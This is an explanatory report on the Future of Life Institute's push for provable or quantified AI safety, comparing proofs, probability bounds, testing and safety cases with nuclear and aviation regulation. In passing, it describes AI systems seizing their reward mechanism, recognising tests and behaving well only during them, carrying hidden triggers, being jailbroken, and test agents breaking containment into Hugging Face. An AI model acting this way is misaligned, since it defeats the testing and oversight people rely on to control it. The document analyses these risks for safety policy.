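# The Future of Life Institute's Campaign for Provable and Quantified AI Safety

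## What is the Future of Life Institute, and what does it want from AI developers?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is an American nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from powerful technologies, especially artificial intelligence. It has more than 35 full-time staff and offices in California, Brussels, London and Washington. In March 2023 it published an open letter calling for a pause in the training of the largest AI models, which set off an international argument about how fast the technology should advance. FLI and a group of allied scientists have since pressed for a more lasting change, in which any company that builds very powerful AI would first show that it is safe. Some of them ask for a mathematical proof, and some for a numerical estimate, such as a chance of disaster below one in a hundred million a year.

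### Founders and money

Five people founded the institute in March 2014, according to Wikipedia's *Future of Life Institute*: the MIT physicist Max Tegmark; Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype; Viktoriya Krakovna, a research scientist at the AI company DeepMind; Meia Chita-Tegmark, a postdoctoral scholar at Tufts University; and Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz. Volunteers ran it at first. The Future of Life Institute's *Our people* lists the same five as its current board. Tegmark was president from the institute's founding until at least December 2025 and is now chair. Aguirre, who was executive director for years, is now president and chief executive.

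Elon Musk gave the institute its first large sum, $10 million, and in 2015 it awarded $6.5 million to 37 researchers working on AI safety. Its revenue was roughly $2 million to $3.3 million a year from 2015 to 2019 and less than half a million in 2020, according to the tax filings in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*. In 2021 it received $670.5 million in contributions. Vitalik Buterin, co-creator of the Ethereum blockchain, made an unconditional gift that year, and the Future of Life Institute's *Finances* page describes him as the largest donor by far.

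The money is harder to trace after that. FLI recorded $379 million of expenses in 2022, and it reported net assets of only $5.1 million at the end of 2024. Yet it says that an endowment from Buterin's gift pays for its work, so the endowment is presumably held by another entity that FLI's filings do not cover. FLI spent $46.2 million in 2025. It takes no money from governments or AI companies, and it names Musk's SpaceXAI among the companies it would refuse. FLI says Buterin has no part in its decisions, but Tallinn, who has also donated, votes as one of its five directors.

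### From grants to campaigns

The Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) early work on AI was friendly to the people building it. *Our history* begins with a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, where AI builders from universities and industry met economists, lawyers and ethicists. A second conference in 2017 produced the Asilomar AI Principles, early guidelines for governing AI, and FLI awarded further rounds of research grants in 2018 and 2021. Its public campaigns in those years were against weapons. It gathered 3,700 scientists in support of the United Nations treaty banning nuclear arms, and it made *Slaughterbots*, a short film about autonomous killer drones that it says has drawn more than 100 million views.

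The 2023 letter directed that campaigning at the AI companies, asking them to stop training anything larger than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released about two weeks before. Since late 2024 FLI has also published the AI Safety Index, a recurring report card in which outside experts grade the companies on safety. In February 2026, Hardin (2026), in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*, announced a campaign aimed at voters called Protect What's Human, with a budget of up to $8 million, starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina.

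That drive is still running. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) lists it on its home page in December 2026, alongside the Index, the one-day Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, and a joint statement called the Pro-Human AI Declaration. AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reported that the declaration's backers include the conservative Steve Bannon, progressives, labour unions and faith groups. FLI's staff has changed to match this work. Twenty people are now listed under policy, including a litigation strategist and a labour organiser, and the institute has one grants manager. Grants still took 58 per cent of its spending in 2025, but FLI gives them for advocacy and public outreach as well as research, and its published accounts do not separate the two.

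Proof is not prominent in FLI's public campaign. Commenting on the November 2026 midterm elections in *Statement*, FLI's head of US policy spoke of chatbot companions for children, replacements for workers and unwanted data centres (Kleinman, 2026). He declared that the "pro-human movement is winning" because voters had embraced candidates who ran on regulating AI, but he gave no vote counts. He asked for "strong and effective guardrails" without mentioning proofs or probabilities.

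### The demand

The Future of Life Institute wants companies to be required to show that a very powerful AI system will be safe before they build or release it. Regulators and the public would not have to show that the system is dangerous, and someone other than the company would decide what counts as safe enough.

FLI's president proposed this as policy in September 2026, while world leaders were discussing AI at the United Nations. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, called on every country to adopt licensing that would "force AI companies to guarantee that systems are controllable and safe", both before development and again before release. He also called for liability, including criminal liability for executives; a halt to recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI; and a market ban on companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* calls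 for independent safety standards and would deny AI companies undue influence over the rules that govern them.

The usual comparison is with industries that already operate under such rules, such as the airlines and drug companies cited in the Future of Life Institute's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) developed the parallel with medicine in *Provably Safe Systems*. A biotech company must satisfy government-appointed experts that a new drug meets safety standards before selling it, which gives the whole industry a reason to invest in clinical trials. They expected the same rule to draw money into AI safety research. Aguirre goes further and wants the guarantee before a company develops the system as well as before release. He did not define "guarantee", attach a probability to it, or name a test that a company would have to pass.

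### What the advocates fear

The demand depends on a particular view of where AI is heading. *The Problem* (2024), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the leading companies' stated goal as AI "general enough to do anything a human can do". MIRI is a nonprofit that expects catastrophe if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade. A system with such general abilities is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Superintelligence goes further, and Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) defines it as AI "vastly more capable than humans". Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models of the day, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades a wider group of nine companies, including Meta,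 the French company Mistral and China's DeepSeek.

FLI's greatest fear is that these companies will cause a loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Alan Turing raised the idea in 1951, when he wrote that we should at some stage "expect the machines to take control". *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives a modern version of the argument in two parts.

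The first half is about why a powerful system might pursue something its makers did not want. To give a machine an open-ended problem, they must define what counts as solving it, and it is hard to write a definition that fully matches what they intend. Even if they define the goal correctly, the system may not end up pursuing it. If people reward a system for pleasing them, one way for it to get the most reward is to take control of the mechanism that gives out the reward. Researchers have seen small versions of both failures in existing systems.

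The second half explains why people would then lose. In a conflict of interests, the more intelligent side has a large advantage, as a grandmaster has over a novice at chess. The fear depends on both halves. A skeptic might reject the first because they think engineers will learn to give machines the right goals, or the second because they think intelligence alone confers little power in the physical world.

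Aguirre uses the phrase more loosely. In September 2026 he said that the companies had "already lost control of their products", which were "escaping containment and committing crimes". He presumably had in mind an incident that summer, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That was a serious failure of containment, but people discovered and investigated it afterwards, whereas they might never recover from what Turing described.

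Programmers write an ordinary program line by line, and other programmers can read it. To make a neural network, engineers instead set up a vast array of numbers, and an automatic training process adjusts them a little at a time until the network gives good answers. What the network has learned is spread across those numbers. Its makers can look at every one of them and still not know why it gave a particular answer, so people call it a black box. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that the inner workings of language models look "far too messy" for easy formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, but they think many researchers have given up too soon on understanding those workings.

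Developers who cannot read a system can still test it, and they mostly rely on testing. Dalrymple and colleagues object that tests can find faults but cannot show that no faults remain. They cite ChatGPT, which OpenAI spent several months evaluating, only for users to find ways around its safety measures within a day of its public release. The example shows that careful testers miss things, but not that they would miss a catastrophe, since what they missed were ways of getting a chatbot to produce forbidden text. A second objection, more relevant to the advocates' fear, is that a capable system might recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts.

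### The allies, and where they part

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, is the ally with the most roles. He co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, has sat on FLI's scientific advisory board, and is one of the seven reviewers who grade the companies for the 2026 Index. In *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, Cumming (2025) quoted him asking for proof that developers can reduce the annual risk of losing control to one in a hundred million, which he described as in line with the requirements for nuclear reactors. He said the companies admit that the risk could be one in ten, one in five or even one in three.

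Steve Omohundro, of a small organisation in Palo Alto called Beneficial AI Research, makes the strictest version of the demand. He had been writing about the safety of autonomous systems since at least 2013. In their 2023 paper, he and Tegmark argued that mathematical proof is the only way to build AGI that people can be sure of controlling. They said that anyone who wants to be certain an AGI will never lie, escape or invent a bioweapon must write those requirements down and never run a version that does not provably obey them.

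The broadest group formed around guaranteed safe AI, a research approach that combines a model of the world, a written safety specification and a verifier that checks the system against both. Seventeen people co-wrote the 2024 paper that named it. David Dalrymple, of the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, and Joar Skalse, of Oxford University, were the lead authors. The others included Tegmark, Russell, Omohundro and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks.

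Although these lists of names overlap, the positions differ. Eight months after Tegmark and Omohundro called proof the only path, both joined Dalrymple and others on a paper that sets a weaker requirement. Dalrymple and colleagues would accept a proof, but also a reliable upper limit on the probability of harm or, where even that is out of reach, an estimate of the limit that improves with more computing time. They would place the burden on developers only above some threshold of risk or capability. Russell also uses the word "proof", but he wants the companies to prove a claim about probability.

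FLI asks for even less in its public statements. In December 2025 Tegmark complained that American AI companies were "less regulated than restaurants" and that they lobbied against binding safety standards. A law could address that complaint by requiring companies only to pass tests chosen by an inspector, without a safety proof or a numerical risk estimate. Many of FLI's newer partners would probably welcome such a law, but by the 2023 paper's argument it would leave the central danger in place.

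### Timeline, 2023 to 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2023 | FLI's open letter calls for a pause on training runs larger than GPT-4. |
| September 2023 | Tegmark and Omohundro publish their case for proof as the only path to controllable AGI. |
| October 2023 | Tegmark speaks at the US Senate's AI Insight Forum. |
| May 2024 | Dalrymple and colleagues set out the guaranteed safe AI approach. |
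| June 2024 | FLI issues a new position statement on AI, covering extreme risk, concentration of power and a pause. |
| November 2024 | FLI publishes the first AI Safety Index, which grades six companies. |
| July 2025 | FLI publishes the second Index. |
| October 2025 | An FLI statement calls for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable, Bloomberg reports. |
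| December 2025 | Russell asks for a one-in-a-hundred-million limit on annual risk as FLI releases the third Index. |
| February 2026 | FLI launches Protect What's Human in five US states. |
| March 2026 | A coalition that FLI helped to assemble publishes the Pro-Human AI Declaration, with 34 principles. |
| July 2026 | FLI publishes the fourth Index, which grades nine companies. |
| September 2026 | Aguirre calls on every country to license AI before development and before release. |
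| November 2026 | Kleinman claims the US midterm elections as a success for the "pro-human movement". |

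## How do provable, bounded and demonstrated safety differ?

When Aguirre asked that companies "guarantee" the safety of their systems, he left regulators to decide what counts as a guarantee. They could ask for provable safety, a mathematical proof that a system, as modelled, meets a precise written requirement (its specification). They could ask for a quantitative safety guarantee, a justified upper limit on the probability of a stated harm over a stated period or amount of use. Or they could settle for demonstrated safety, where the developer uses tests and argument to persuade a reviewer that the system is safe enough, with or without putting a number on the risk.

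Suppose a company wants a licence for an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) that pays people's bills. The agent must never send money without the owner's authorisation. The regulator would receive quite different evidence under each standard.

| | Provable safety | Quantitative safety guarantee | Demonstrated safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer submits | A written rule, the payment code, and a proof that the code obeys the rule | A limit, such as one unauthorised payment per million, with test results and the calculation | An argument that the agent is safe enough for this job, with tests, design records and monitoring plans |
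| Who checks it | A proof-checking program, and people who read the rule | Statisticians, who also examine how the developer chose the tests | Expert reviewers, who look for gaps in the argument |
| What would refute it | An error in the proof, or a bad payment that the rule permits | Too many failures, or tests unlike real use | A hazard that the developer left out, or evidence too weak for the claim |
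| What remains uncertain | Whether the rule and the model fit the world | Whether the tests were lucky, and whether future payments will resemble them | How large the remaining risk is |

### What a proof covers

The developer could put a small conventional program between the agent and the bank, and prove that this gate releases a payment only when it comes with the owner's digital signature for that amount and payee. This would be wiser and easier than attempting a proof about the neural network that reads the bills. The gate stops any unsigned payment, however the agent goes wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues would allow a guarantee of this kind even if the AI inside the system "remains uninterpretable".

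The regulator does not have to follow the proof either. Finding a proof can be very hard, but a program of a few hundred lines can check one, so people need only trust the checker. They still have to read the specification, and it is easy to leave something out of it. A thief who steals the owner's signing key can satisfy the gate, and so can a fraudster if the agent's bad summary leads the owner to sign the fraudster's bill. Attackers have also broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical behaviour of the hardware.

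Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argued that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, which the real product may not match. Engineers in other fields allow for such gaps by adding a margin, such as making a beam stronger than the calculation requires. That rarely works for software, which tends to fail on particular combinations of events rather than when a measurable load gets too high.

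The advocates accept this condition. Tegmark helped write the *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a research agenda drawn up around a conference of more than 100 participants. It describes formal verification as "a 100% guarantee given specified assumptions" and acknowledges that existing methods could not yet give strong assurance about how the most advanced AI systems behave.

### Adding the chance of being wrong

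To turn a proof into a real-world probability of safety, the regulator has to account for the chance that the proof's assumptions are false. In a simple case given by Dalrymple and colleagues, the model of the world is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, so a system proved safe over n steps will actually be safe with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in a billion per payment, the agent gets through a million payments safely with a probability of at least 99.9 per cent. That minimum falls to about 37 per cent if ε is one in a million.

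Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, gave a more general formula. Let X be the catastrophe, and A the event that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

An expert who calculates the risk of a catastrophe gives only P(X | A), the probability of the catastrophe (X) if the expert's argument (A) is sound. Suppose that probability is one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall risk is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the expert's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

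For a proof, P(X | A), the probability of harm if the argument is sound, is zero, so all the risk comes from the possibility of error. If the payment gate's specification has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a hole, and a hole would have a 1 in 10 chance of leading to an unauthorised payment within a year, the annual risk is 1 in 10,000.

As evidence of how often careful work is wrong, Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received the scrutiny that the top ones do. They also cite hospital studies in which 1 to 2 per cent of drug administrations involved a dose error. Neither figure applies closely to machine-checked proofs, because a proof checker would catch most arithmetic errors, though not a mistaken model. The error rate for proofs is unknown. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation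 of ultra-high dependability…*, complained that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property of software turned out to be false.

A second, independent argument for the same conclusion would reduce the risk, because both arguments would have to fail. But anyone who claims a risk of one in a hundred million needs either extraordinary confidence in their reasoning or a separate reason to expect little harm if that reasoning fails.

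A proof is a special case of a bound, in which the upper limit on the probability of failure is zero, relative to the model. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verification methods from 0 to 10, and they put formal proof on level 9 along with any other sound upper limit on the probability of failure.

### How many tests would a bound need?

A developer might skip the proof and run the agent many times instead. If the agent fails with probability p on each payment, and the payments are independent, the probability of n payments without a failure is (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians consider a result implausible if its probability is below 5 per cent. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 shows that p could be as large as roughly 3/n before a run without failures became implausible.

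Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons of this rule because some were claiming that no patient had died in their operations. If none of 300 patients dies, the risk of death could still be as high as 1 per cent. The rule is a good approximation when there are more than 30 patients.

For the payment agent, three million payments without a failure would support a limit of one failure in a million, and 300 million would support a limit of one in a hundred million. A single failure would raise the number of payments needed for the second limit to about 474 million.

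These numbers are large but manageable. If the agent takes a minute to handle a bill, one copy would need about 570 years to handle 300 million bills, and 10,000 copies would need three weeks. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. Testers now had to ask instead whether the simulation was faithful, and whether the program that marked each result right or wrong could be trusted.

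Russell's limit is much harder to test because it concerns the chance of losing control in a given year. Each trial would be a year in which the world lived with the AI, and the developer would need 300 million trials. Running many copies at once would not help much, since they would have the same flaws and operate on the same planet. After a failure, there might be nobody able to repair the system and start again.

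### Why engineers gave up on testing alone

Engineers of aircraft software ran into this problem decades ago. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, it would run for about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait for a first failure to 114 years, but testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of such expensive equipment.

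Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, then examined two ways to reduce the amount of testing needed. One is to find and repair bugs, measure how the failure rate falls, and extrapolate. In an earlier experiment, one program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after the first repair and less than 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would be reliable enough for the flight computer after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug would take 340,000 years, because the bugs that remain rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini mention some large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of operation.

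The other way is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs, and versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli add that no practical experiment could confirm independence at the very low failure rates that matter, because the testers would have to wait centuries for a joint failure.

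The same assumption appears in proposals for AI. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest combining several models to detect malicious inputs, which would multiply their small failure rates together if the failures were independent. They state this condition, but it is hard to meet when companies have trained the models on much the same text.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program, and then watches it run for 1,000 hours without failing, should give only even odds that it will run for another 1,000 without failing. To give even odds for a billion hours, they would first have to watch it run for a billion hours without failing. Testers would need less time if they began with a strong and well-founded belief that the program was reliable, but then most of their confidence would come from that belief rather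 than from the testing.

On a web page that Butler curated, NASA argued that since nobody can measure such low failure rates, engineers must use the most rigorous method available, which it took to be formal methods. Littlewood and Strigini instead wanted to keep the probabilities and admit how weak they were. In their 2011 article they recommended stating every claim as a limit together with one's confidence in it. They also pointed out that proofs and good engineering practice are evidence that a program contains no faults at all, rather than evidence for any particular small failure rate. On that view, the developer of the payment gate might claim to be 99 per cent sure that the gate is free of faults, which a regulator could at least challenge.

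### When the trials are not independent

The 3/n rule also requires that the tests resemble real use and do not influence one another. Attackers can break the first condition. Suppose the payment agent misbehaves only when a bill contains a certain odd string, which honest customers produce once in a billion bills. The developer could easily run 300 million tests without seeing it. A thief who discovers the string will put it in every bill, and the failure rate on those bills will be 100 per cent. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a worse possibility, in which someone plants a hidden trigger that testers cannot feasibly find unless they already know it.

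Conditions can change after testing even if nobody intends harm. Dalrymple and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that covers a million miles safely. Other drivers then get used to such cars and start to drive more aggressively around them. The test results were accurate for the earlier traffic, but that traffic no longer exists. If an AI system recognised tests and behaved differently during them, its behaviour in use would differ from its test results from the first day.

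The system being tested also changes. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair may introduce a fault worse than the one it fixed, so a cautious tester would want a long run without failures after every fix. An AI company that updates its models every few months would have to restart the count of 300 million each time, unless it could show that the update had not changed the relevant behaviour.

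He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, try to deal with these objections while keeping a number. They write about AI that controls physical machines such as cars and robots, and they compare three approaches:

- Empirical evaluation means running many tests, usually in simulation, and estimating the failure rate.
- Provable deterministic safety means proving that the system is safe in every possible situation, which they consider impractical for complex machines.
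- Provable probabilistic safety, which they favour, means proving that the overall failure rate is below a chosen threshold.

The approach that He and colleagues favour is a quantitative safety guarantee, though they call it something else. Engineers first identify the situations in which they can prove the system safe. For the rest, the developer takes the failure rate from simulated tests and adds allowances for sampling error, for differences between the simulated and real machine, and for differences between the simulated and real world. The total must stay below the threshold. Where people may react to the machine or try to defeat it, the developer would assume the worst behaviour that is reasonable to expect, given the law and knowledge of the field.

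For the payment agent, this would mean proving that the gate stops unsigned payments and then estimating how often thieves steal keys or trick owners into signing. The method lets a regulator see the uncertainties but does not remove them, and He and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to calculate how much a simulated world differs from the real one. They rate their approach as reliable as a full proof and almost as feasible as simulation, but for complicated systems it is still a research plan.

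### Safety cases

Many of the regulator's worries about the payment agent, such as whether the bank will reverse a bad payment or whether anyone reads the fraud alerts, fall outside any proof or test count. A safety case can address them. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and they have since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

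The developer starts with a main claim, such as that the agent is safe enough to pay household bills of up to £500, and divides it into smaller claims. One might be that the gate stops unsigned payments, supported by the proof. Another might be that owners seldom sign a misleading request, supported by a trial on real customers. So a safety case can contain both a proof and a bound. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists formal methods as one of seven families of evidence, alongside others such as experiments, expert opinion and data from use.

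A developer can also make a safety case without a proof or a number. The reviewer then has to judge how much a good design process or a good record is worth, and may be too generous. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if a development method has succeeded in all of its n previous uses, someone with no other information should expect it to succeed next time with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the next product still has a one in twelve chance of falling short.

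Safety engineers call a safety case that merely rubber-stamps a decision "paper safety". Feakins and colleagues think that AI developers risk producing it. In older industries, they say, engineers begin the safety case when they begin the design and maintain it until they retire the product. AI safety cases mostly concern the moment of release, and in them developers argue that a finished model is safe because testers found nothing badly wrong with it. An aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and test flights are only part of the evidence.

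This is a fair criticism of the AI safety cases, but older practice will not transfer easily. It relies on clear system boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing, and modern AI has none of these, as *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* points out. Engineers in the older industries also know less than one might expect about how well their methods work. Littlewood and Strigini called it "astonishing" that engineers who used a major international safety standard could not agree on what reliability they could claim by following it.

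### What the law usually asks for

Legislators seldom write any of the three standards explicitly into law. They are more likely to use a phrase such as "reasonable care" or "reasonable assurance", both of which have appeared in American AI bills.

Reasonable care is the ordinary test in negligence law. After an unauthorised payment, a court would ask whether the developer took the precautions that a sensible company would have taken. Judges sometimes weigh the cost of a precaution against the probability and size of the harm it would have prevented, but the law sets no upper limit on risk. A careful developer might escape liability even if its product turned out to be dangerous. A proof or a safety case would help its defence, but the law would not require either.

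American regulators must have reasonable assurance that a nuclear power station or high-risk medical device is safe before they license or approve it. The applicant has to supply the evidence in advance, which is much of what FLI wants for AI. But the phrase "reasonable assurance" doesn't itself specify a numerical limit on risk, and a regulator can be reasonably assured without a mathematical proof. The standard is closest to demonstrated safety, with an official reviewing the evidence.

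Judges who do receive a very small risk estimate have reason to be wary of it. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) discusses the safety assessment of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared might destroy the Earth. It suggests that the assessment had roughly a one-in-ten or one-in-a-hundred chance of containing an error, and that this chance largely determines the upper bound on the risk. The true risk may be far lower, because the collider could be harmless even if the assessment was flawed. To apply Ord's formula, a court would also need to estimate how likely disaster was if the physicists had made a mistake.

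## Do nuclear, aviation and drug rules support the demand?

American law makes some companies show that a product is safe before exposing the public to it, and advocates of AI regulation often cite those laws. When the Future of Life Institute released its second AI Safety Index in July 2025, Tegmark called for binding standards "like we have for medicine, food and airplanes". He and Omohundro had earlier used the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as their model. Russell drew on nuclear power for his limit of one in a hundred million a year on the risk of losing control of AI. In the institute's Winter 2025 Index, he called that limit "in line with nuclear reactor requirements".

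The comparison has since spread to news coverage. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing just before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

Nuclear, aviation and drug regulators all put the burden of showing safety on the company, but none of them requires a mathematical proof. U.S. rules do not require reactors to meet Russell's number.

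### How engineers calculate the risk of a reactor accident

Serious reactor accidents are too rare for engineers to estimate their frequency by counting them, so they use probabilistic risk assessment. They list the events that could start an accident, work out which further failures would let it get worse, and combine the probabilities. A fault tree is a diagram of how the failures combine. Engineers multiply the probabilities when several things must all fail, and add them when any one failure is enough (which is accurate when the probabilities are small).

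Take an invented reactor in which a cooling pipe breaks once in 100 years. The emergency cooling system has two pumps, either of which can do the job, and one power supply that feeds both. Each pump fails one time in 100, and the power supply one time in 10,000. Then

P(cooling fails) ≈ (1/100 × 1/100) + 1/10,000 = 2/10,000.

Since the pipe breaks once a century, this accident damages the core about once every 500,000 years. If the containment building around the reactor then fails one time in ten, a large amount of radioactive material escapes about once every five million years.

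That calculation treats the pumps as independent, but they may come from the same factory and share a flooded basement. If one pump failure in ten has a cause that also disables the other pump, both pumps fail about once in 1,000 attempts, and the large release happens about once in 850,000 years. The risk is nearly six times higher, although each pump is as reliable as before. The plant would also break a rule in Canada, India and Romania that a safety system must fail less than once in 1,000 demands (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026, *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment*).

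### Is one in a hundred million a nuclear requirement?

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, adopted its safety goals in 1986. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025) sets out their history. The goals are qualitative. A plant should add no significant risk to anyone's life and health, and society should bear no more risk from it than from other practical ways of making electricity. The NRC added two numerical objectives. For people living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1 per cent of their risk from all other accidents, and the plant should add at most 0.1 per cent to their risk of dying of cancer.

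Those objectives are difficult to calculate for each plant, so NRC staff also use benchmarks for core damage and radioactive releases. All of these figures are less strict than Russell's.

| American figure | Yearly probability | Multiple of Russell's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Core damage, per reactor | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Large early release (before people nearby can evacuate), per reactor | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 |
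| Large release at any time, per reactor (1986 guideline) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 |
| Fatal cancer, for a person within ten miles | 1 in 500,000 | 200 |
| Prompt death, for a person within a mile | 1 in 2,000,000 | 50 |

Other countries are sometimes stricter, but they do not reach his figure for reactor accidents either. The strictest figures in the international survey that Gordon and colleagues summarise are one in a million for core damage and one in ten million for a large release. Switzerland and Slovenia use one in a hundred million, but only to limit how much a plant modification may add to the yearly chance of a large early release.

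Russell seems to have derived his figure himself. In the interview *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), he started from an acceptable meltdown risk of one in ten million a year and concluded that the limit for extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. The columnist Tanit Koch reports that he started from one in a million. Both starting points are far stricter than the American benchmark for core damage. If he had started from that benchmark and made it stricter by the same factor of ten to a hundred, his limit would have been between one in 100,000 and one in a million.

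Still, Russell's limit of one in a hundred million may be too lenient for extinction. Extinction is much more than a hundred times worse than a meltdown, and some regulators require large disasters to be disproportionately rare. The Dutch limit on an accident that kills n people near a plant is one in a thousand divided by n squared, so an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times less likely. The formula gives one in ten million for 100 deaths and reaches Russell's figure at about 316 deaths. Dutch regulators did not write it with extinction in mind, but for the whole human population it would give less than one in 10²², which no one could ever demonstrate.

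The reactor benchmarks apply to a single reactor, and the United States has more than 90. If each only just met the core-damage benchmark, Americans could expect a damaged core about once a century. Russell's limit presumably has to cover everyone who builds dangerous AI, since humanity can lose control only once, so a regulator would have to divide it among the companies. He also said in the interview that today's systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. The executives he was answering had put the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent, but did not say over what period. His multiple follows from 10 per cent only if the risk is spread over 10 to 100 years.

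### Targets without the force of a licence condition

In the United States, a company gets a licence for a nuclear plant by complying with detailed rules on design, construction and operation. The NRC uses its goals mainly to judge whether those rules are good enough, and a plant does not have to meet the goals to get a licence. In 1990 the commissioners told NRC staff that the calculations were still so uncertain that numerical objectives "should not be used as licensing standards or requirements".

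The NRC has since given risk calculations a larger role. *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), by the law firm K&L Gates, describes them as central to decisions about safety equipment and emergency planning under Part 53, an optional new set of rules for reactors. But applicants propose their own risk measures and targets, and the NRC (2026) told commenters that no single requirement decides whether a plant is "safe enough". In August, the NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guide* (2026) was still asking for comments on how applicants should choose their targets.

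Some European countries offer better precedents for a binding number. Swiss law limits the chance of core damage at existing nuclear plants to one in 10,000 a year, and the Dutch regulator's limit is a hundred times tighter. But regulators in Belgium, Germany, Spain and Sweden set no numerical criteria.

The NRC left sabotage out of the trial safety goals it published in 1983 because it had no basis for measuring that risk. Its engineers could estimate how often a pump would break, but not how often someone would try to break it. This omission matters for AI because the advocates mainly fear a system that would look for ways around its safeguards, which is closer to sabotage than to equipment failure.

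### The first big calculation, and its error bars

American officials licensed reactors for years before anyone could estimate these probabilities. They assumed worst-case outcomes for certain accidents, required strong containment buildings, and favoured sites away from cities. The first full calculation was the government's 1975 Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400).

After fierce criticism of the study, the NRC set up an outside review under the physicist Harold Lewis. According to an NRC history, Lewis's group praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible", and it objected that the summary's "soothing tones" did not reflect the uncertainty in the estimates. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and agreed that the study's peer review had been inadequate.

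About ten weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The discredited study had identified small coolant leaks and operator errors as important causes of meltdowns, and both contributed to this one. Use of the method then revived. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, a consultants' report on the dispute, concluded that the study had most likely overstated the average risk by a factor of 12 and that its error bars were too narrow by a factor of 13.

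Experience since then gives a rough check. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima ruined five cores, or one per 4,000 reactor-years. That is worse than the American benchmark, though Western regulators would not have licensed Chernobyl's design. Three of the five cores were at Fukushima, where one tsunami knocked out the cooling of neighbouring reactors within days. Engineers had mostly calculated the risk for one reactor at a time. Gordon and colleagues describe regulators as still working out how to set goals for a whole site.

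### Aircraft, and the software exception

For airliners, American and European rules require that any failure likely to destroy the aircraft be "extremely improbable", which regulators interpret as about one in a billion per flight hour. They based this number on accident records, which showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, with roughly a tenth caused by faulty aircraft systems. For new designs to do no worse, their system failures together could cause at most one such accident in ten million hours. Regulators divided this limit equally among the roughly 100 possible catastrophic failures they assumed an airliner has.

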